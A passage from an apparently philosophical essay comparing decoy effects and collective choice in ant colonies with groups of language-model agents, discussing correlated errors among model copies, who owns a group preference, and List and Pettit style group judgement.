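The second result could easily happen. Suppose each of 100 agents inspects one flat and supports it if it is good enough. With two flats, 48 agents support A and 52 support B. Experimenters then add a decoy near B, and 10 of the agents that would have found B find the decoy instead. Support is now 48 for A, 42 for B and 10 for the decoy. If agents then join the largest camp, the group switches from B to A, even though no agent has changed how it judges a flat.

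It would therefore help to run the group test twice, once with every agent seeing all the flats and once with each agent seeing only one. If groups resisted the usual decoy effect only in the second version, their consistency would probably come from how little each member had seen, as it seems to in ant colonies.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes a traffic simulation guided by a language model. Adding a third road drew travellers towards the existing road that was clearly better than it, and few took the third road itself. This looks like a decoy effect in a population, but the travellers did not have to agree on a road, so the result is better evidence about many separate choices than about a choice by the group.

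### How agent groups differ from colonies

Natural selection has acted on whole colonies, which helps to explain why their members' dispositions fit together so well. It also gives us a standard for judging a colony's choice a mistake. Designers, by contrast, assemble groups of artificial agents, sometimes for a single task, and agents that work well alone may combine badly. For these groups, the designers' purpose can serve as the standard. Cody and colleagues, for example, could call their robots' bias towards nearby targets a fault because they wanted the robots to find the best target. But a group makes no mistake by settling on option M when Q would have served equally well.

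Agents in a group may also be copies of one model. As with Condorcet's jurors, their majority vote is more reliable than a single agent's only if their errors tend to cancel out. Copies that all make the same mistakes gain nothing from voting. Ants differ in how choosy they are, which can help a colony choose well. Copies can differ too, if designers give them different information or instructions, or if they build up different histories as they interact.

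If a hundred agents based on one model share a preference, it might belong to each agent, to the group or to the model. The closest equivalent in ants is a preference that a whole species shares, and we don't usually say that the species wants a dark nest.

The members' states are also far richer than an ant's. A scout has usually seen one site and probably has no idea of a goal that "we" are pursuing, whereas a language-model agent can read reports on every option, describe the group's goal and argue about what the group should do. This partly weakens the case for attitudes that belong to the group, because Rupert's argument applies best when the members' own attitudes can explain what happens. But it also strengthens the case, because agents can vote on separate propositions and draw conclusions from the results. They could therefore form the kind of group List and Pettit describe, which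 reaches a judgement that most of its members reject, though Moen's objection about strategic voting could then apply.

Designers can also let one agent read all the reports and decide for the rest. The group's preference would then be hard to separate from that agent's. A similar problem arises when an ant colony is divided and one ant does most of the carrying.
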